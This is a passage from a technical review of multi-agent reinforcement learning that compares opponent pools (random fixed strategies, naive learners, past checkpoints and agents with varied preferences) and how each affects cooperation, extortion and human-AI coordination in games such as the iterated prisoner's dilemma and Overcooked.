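The normalised entropy of the game results is 1 if wins, draws and losses are equally common and 0 if every game ends the same way. If 90 per cent of games are draws and the rest are split evenly between wins and losses, it is about 0.36. In ordinary self-play it soon fell close to zero. When every game has the same result, no result is better than expected, and the agent stops learning even if its strategy is poor.

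Wang and colleagues dealt with this by changing the advantages rather than the opponents. Their program keeps a fast and a slow running average of the reward. When the two averages agree and match entropy is low, it treats learning as stuck. It then uses the highest value the fast average has reached as the baseline for the most common result, and the lowest as the baseline for all other results. Suppose draws dominate and the fast average has ranged from −0.3 to 0.3. With this adjustment at full strength, a draw gets an advantage of −0.3 and a rare win gets 1.3, so the agent moves away from the strategy that keeps producing draws.

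In Negotiation, the 4-billion-parameter model trained this way won an average of 32 per cent of games against three stronger models, compared with 21 per cent for the best of the other training methods. It used no stored opponents, so a buffer isn't the only way to restart stalled self-play. The result may not transfer to social dilemmas. Two greedy players in Split No-Comm also produce the same result every time, but a rule that favours rare results would reward successful exploitation as readily as cooperation.

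*MARSHAL* (2025) compares self-play with training against fixed expert opponents in board and card games. The models trained against fixed experts overfitted. One could still play Kuhn poker, a tiny form of poker, but scored zero in the other five games. A fixed expert is very different from a growing collection of past versions, so this result is evidence against narrow sets of opponents more than against high values of ρ. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) varies its opponents' strength, from programs that move at random to ones that search ahead, but not their age.

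Testing the buffer further would not take much computing time. Piche and colleagues report that a run of Split No-Comm takes about 12 hours on one H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI. Five more runs without the buffer would take 60 hours. If all five also became greedy, the chance of such a split under the same Fisher test would fall from 0.06 to about 0.004. Comparing five values of ρ with eight seeds each would take about 480 hours, or 20 days on a single processor.

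## Opponents from outside the agent's own history

Without the shaping term, Piche and colleagues' language models became greedy even though they played half of their games against their own past versions. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, also set aside half of all games for stored opponents, but these were random fixed strategies instead of past versions. Their agents learned to cooperate in the IPD with ordinary reinforcement learning and no shaping term.

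### Random strategies in the prisoner's dilemma

In this version of the game, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. Each game lasts 100 rounds.

Each fixed opponent's policy consists of five probabilities, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The learning agents are small recurrent networks that can remember the whole game. They play half of their games against each other and half against the fixed opponents, and they are not told which kind they are facing.

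Weis and colleagues used two learning methods. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. The other was their own, predictive policy improvement (PPI), in which a network learns to predict the next moves and rewards. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds after each possible move a, and then plays a with a probability proportional to

p(a) · e^(βQ(a)), with β = 0.01,

where p(a) is the network's prediction of how likely the agent is to play a, and Q(a) is the simulated reward. If one move earns 10 points more than the other in simulation, its odds rise by about 10 per cent. The network then trains on the new games, and the next improvement starts from there.

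With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection without the fixed opponents, and also when they kept the fixed opponents but received a description of their opponent before each game. This description listed the opponent's probabilities if it was fixed, and zeros if it was another learner. These results are averages over 10 seeds.

Agents don't learn to cooperate directly from the fixed opponents. Against them, an agent that always defects earns an average of 1 point per round in a long game, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Constant cooperation earns more than constant defection against only about 7 per cent of random strategies. An agent that treated all its opponents alike would therefore learn to defect. The test with descriptions suggests that cooperation between learners depends instead on having to work out who the opponent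 is.

The test without fixed opponents isolates their effect less well for PPI than for A2C. PPI agents normally start with a network trained on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. For this test, Weis and colleagues replaced those games with random sequences of moves, so the agents lost both their varied opponents and the advantage of having already learned to predict them. A2C agents never had that advantage and still needed the fixed opponents.

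### From inference to cooperation

Weis and colleagues propose a chain of causes and tested its links separately, mainly with PPI:

1. *Inferring the opponent.* They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. When it then met a particular strategy, it found a good reply within the game. Its parameters didn't change during the game, so it was adapting from its memory of earlier rounds alone. This is called in-context learning.
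2. *Becoming open to extortion.* They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
3. *Mutual extortion.* They trained two of the extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and over many games the parameter updates made both more cooperative.
4. *Cooperation in the mixed pool.* With half of the games against fixed opponents, all of this can happen in one training run. The fixed opponents keep the agents adapting, which gives the other learners something to extort.

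These two extortioners end up cooperating because they keep learning, whereas two fixed extortion strategies end up defecting against each other. Suppose an extortioner cooperates 70 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 point and gets back 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 on average, a gain of 0.4. The extortioner gains 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. If both players use this strategy, each can gain 0.4 by cooperating more often, so ordinary learning leads them away from mutual defection.

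This also explains why the descriptions were harmful. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can defect and doesn't have to adapt during the game, so the other learner cannot influence it. But in the mixed pool, an agent that ignored its opponent's behaviour would lose points against the fixed strategies.

Games from early in the mixed training fit this account. Both PPI and A2C agents first tried to extort another learner, and cooperation rose later in the same game. The agents mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

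The evidence for the third link is weaker with A2C. Two A2C extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five seeds they could later return to defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. In the mixed pool, A2C agents cooperated reliably. Continuing to play fixed opponents may have kept them adapting, but the mixed run also used a higher learning rate and an entropy bonus ten times as large.

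The experiment also provides little evidence about what share of games agents should play against fixed opponents. Weis and colleagues tested half and none. In the first step above, an agent played only fixed opponents, but it had no other learner to cooperate with. A share of 10 per cent might be enough to keep agents adapting, or it might have no effect.

### Opponents that learn during the encounter

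The idea that extortion can lead to cooperation comes from an earlier study by many of the same researchers, *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025), which mixed two kinds of learner. A naive agent remembers only the current game and updates its parameters after each batch of games. A learning-aware agent remembers a whole series of games, so it can see how a naive opponent changes from one game to the next.

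In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), each series had 20 games of 10 rounds. After each game, the naive opponent updated its parameters using 16 games played in parallel. The learning-aware agent's update credited each of its moves with the rewards from all later games in the series. If punishing a defection lost the agent points at first but taught the naive opponent to cooperate, the update could reinforce the punishment.

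The outcome depended on the mixture:

| Share of naive opponents | What the learning-aware agents learned |
|---|---|
| 0% | Mutual defection |
| 75% | To cooperate with each other and extort naive agents |
| 100% | To extort naive agents |

More games against naive opponents are therefore not always better. An agent learns to influence others in these games, while games against other learning-aware agents turn extortion into cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues used 75 per cent naive opponents in every mixed pool of neural networks and report no other share between 0 and 100 per cent.

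Meulemans and colleagues also studied the five-number policies with exact gradients. Plain self-play can't move these policies away from constant defection, but a naive learner can still learn to cooperate, so rewarding it for cooperating increases the agent's later return. They checked numerically that mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium with any nonzero share of naive learners. The gradient increases only the probability of cooperating after the agent defected and its opponent cooperated.

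In eight runs, the agents started close to constant defection, with a 1 per cent chance of cooperating in every situation. The agents first learned to influence naive opponents and only later to cooperate fully with each other. So a small share of naive learners removes the trap in principle, but the result doesn't show how long an agent would take to escape if that share were, say, 5 per cent.

Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in the mixed pool either, because an agent can teach naive learners to cooperate faster with a slightly different strategy. The agents that moved away from tit-for-tat still cooperated fully with each other.

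A similar balance appears in LOLA, which simulates an opponent's learning steps. LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated one or a few steps, but with 20 they tried to extort each other and earned little. Adding some of the ordinary gradient, which treats the opponent as fixed, improved the results. Meulemans and colleagues gave the shaping gradient a weight of 1 for one or two steps, 0.75 for three, 0.6 for ten and 0.4 for 20. They mixed gradients rather than games, but the pattern suggests that the right mixture depends on how strongly an agent tries to shape its opponent.

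The results depended on the learning rule as well as the pool of opponents. Agents that used M-FOS with the same mixture of opponents ended up defecting, because M-FOS updates give too much weight to rewards from the current game. When an M-FOS agent instead trained against an agent that used the new rule, both averaged about 0.85 points per round, close to the 1 point for full cooperation.

The method also worked in CleanUp-lite, where two players collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Each player would prefer the other to clean it. Agents trained with 75 per cent naive opponents collected more apples, shared the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less than agents trained with earlier methods.

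In CleanUp-lite, the naive opponents started each series as copies of the learning-aware agents, since learning the game from scratch would have taken too long. They therefore didn't start with unusual strategies. They differed from ordinary self-play opponents because they remembered less and, unlike a frozen checkpoint of any age, kept learning during the series.

### Training a partner for people

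If two players always receive the same reward, neither can gain by exploiting the other, and old checkpoints become useful in a different way. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained agents for a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put tomatoes in pots, and deliver soup, and both receive the same reward for each delivery.

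Self-play agents do well here with copies of themselves but often do badly with other partners. When two cooks meet in a narrow passage, they can get past each other if both step to their left or both step to their right, but an agent that has only played itself may know just one of these options. A person may also be slow or stand in the way, which a well-trained copy never does.

Strouse and colleagues dealt with both problems by a method they call Fictitious Co-Play:

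1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each with a different seed.
2. Save three checkpoints of each: untrained, at half of its final reward, and fully trained.
3. Freeze all 96 checkpoints and train a new agent with partners drawn uniformly from them.

The partners differ in habits because they come from separate runs, and in skill because they are saved at different checkpoints. The new agent never plays itself or its own past versions. A third of its partners are untrained. In the IPD, such partners would teach it to defect, but in the kitchen, the best response to one is to work around it and cook the soup alone.

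Strouse and colleagues tested the value of past checkpoints by training other agents with only the 32 fully trained partners. They also varied the partners' networks, so that some were smaller or had no memory. The table gives average deliveries per game over five seeds.

| Test partner | All checkpoints | Fully trained only | All checkpoints, varied networks | Fully trained only, varied networks |
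|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

When the agent played with a model that imitated human players, leaving past checkpoints out of the training pool cut deliveries by more than half. Using varied networks made up for part of the loss but added nothing if the pool already held past checkpoints. Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained partners together, so the test doesn't show which mattered more. The gap was also large with untrained partners, which is unsurprising because only the full pool contained any.

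The result also held with people in an online study, where 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. They delivered significantly more soup with partners trained on all checkpoints than with partners trained only on finished agents. They also preferred the full method to ordinary self-play and to an agent trained on recorded human games. People often stood still, which Strouse and colleagues point out self-play agents rarely encounter in training.

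Strouse and colleagues report that using several seeds was also crucial, so these experiments do not show that one agent's own history would have been enough. They warn that a harder game might need an unrealistically large number of runs. If a game had ten independent choices like the one between left and right, there would be 1,024 combinations, and 32 runs could cover at most about 3 per cent of them.

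Later results make it less clear how much of the benefit came from different habits. *OvercookedV2* (2025) found that agents in the original kitchens failed with new partners mainly because they reached situations they had never seen. Agents trained from a wider range of situations did well with partners from other runs, so clumsy checkpoints may help in these kitchens mostly by creating unfamiliar situations. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained a single policy on a huge number of kitchens, and it cooperated better with agents from other runs than policies trained with varied partners did. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combined both kinds of variety and outperformed existing methods.

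Training partners from different random seeds may not make them behave differently. According to *PopGen* (2026), most partners produced by self-play and Fictitious Co-Play concentrated on fetching onions, and agents trained with them scored zero with their worst new partners. Using a pool of partners chosen to behave differently helped, but average scores rose little once the pool had more than four members.

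### Varied partners without reciprocity

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tried a similar approach where interests conflict. They made their opponents different by changing what each one wanted. With an angle θ, an agent maximised

own reward · cos θ + others' average reward · sin θ.

An angle of 0° makes an agent selfish, a negative angle makes it competitive, and 60° or 75° makes it care more about others than about itself. The researchers trained four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, froze them, and then trained a selfish agent against this pool.

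In a stag hunt, the selfish agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, which is the best reply to each. In the prisoner's dilemma, it always defected, since defection is the best reply to both the committed cooperators and the committed defectors in the pool.

The payoffs explain why none of the generous agents retaliated. They were the same as in the first IPD table (3, 1, 5 and 0). For a single choice, an agent with an angle of 60° values the outcomes as follows:

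| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4.10 | 4.33 |
| Defect | 2.50 | 1.37 |

The agent does better by cooperating whatever the other player does, so it has no reason to punish a defector. Changing the agents' preferences made them behave differently from one another but didn't make any of them respond to others.

Madhushani and colleagues also applied Fictitious Co-Play to these games by adding an early and a middle checkpoint of each agent to the pool. This tests whether old checkpoints help a selfish learner in a social dilemma, although the checkpoints came from other agents. The researchers paired the trained agents with unfamiliar partners, including tit-for-tat players, and scaled the scores so that the best agent in each test got 1 and the worst got 0.

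| Game | Varied preferences, final agents | With checkpoints | Selfish pool, final agents | With checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Chicken | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Externality mushrooms | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Past checkpoints helped only in the mushroom game, where five players gather food that runs out if everyone is greedy. A selfish player does best by eating mushrooms that reward only the eater if others hold back, and mushrooms with a shared reward if they don't. Because the checkpoints were less skilled partners, they may have given the agent practice at judging which kind to eat. In the prisoner's dilemma, the checkpoints did nothing to make cooperation more rewarding. The scores come from only three training runs per pool, so small differences mean little.

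### What one agent's history may lack

The pools differ both in what they contain and in how often the agents meet stored or naive opponents:

| Pool | Share of training games | What it adds to one agent's history |
|---|---|---|
| Random fixed strategies | 50% | Responses the agent has never used, including reciprocity |
| Naive learners | 75% | Opponents that change when the agent rewards or punishes them |
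| Checkpoints from 32 separate runs | 100% | Habits that other runs happened to learn |
| Agents with different preferences | 100% | Skilled players that cooperate or defect for reasons of their own |

An agent's checkpoints lie along one path through the space of possible strategies. A naive learner's path in the IPD usually runs from random play to constant defection. The best reply to every version on that path is the same, so the agent never needs to work out which one it is playing. Random strategies cover the whole space, and many of them react strongly to the previous round. This probably explains why random strategies could produce cooperation where a naive learner's own past versions could not, but Weis and colleagues did not try past versions. The games Weis and colleagues used were also ten times as long as the language models' games, which gave the agents far more time to identify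 and influence an opponent.

Running several learners side by side is another way to get different opponents. Wolfe and Plotkin found that populations cooperated if their learning rates varied, but less reliably in small groups. With 10 learners, some runs ended in cooperation and others in defection under the same conditions, while groups of 1,000 nearly always gave the same result. Varied rates also made cooperation more stable. In 500 simulations with varied rates, reciprocity always recovered after Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed the strategies of a random part of a cooperating population, whereas it never recovered with equal rates.

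Random strategies are easy to produce for the IPD because five numbers describe a complete player. In the Coin Game, a network with random parameters mostly wanders, and in a negotiation game, a language model that produces random text can't take part. An agent's own checkpoints, however, can already play. They could be more useful if they resumed learning for a few games after being loaded, much as the naive opponents in CleanUp-lite did. The current agent could then learn whether rewarding or punishing a checkpoint changes how the checkpoint plays.
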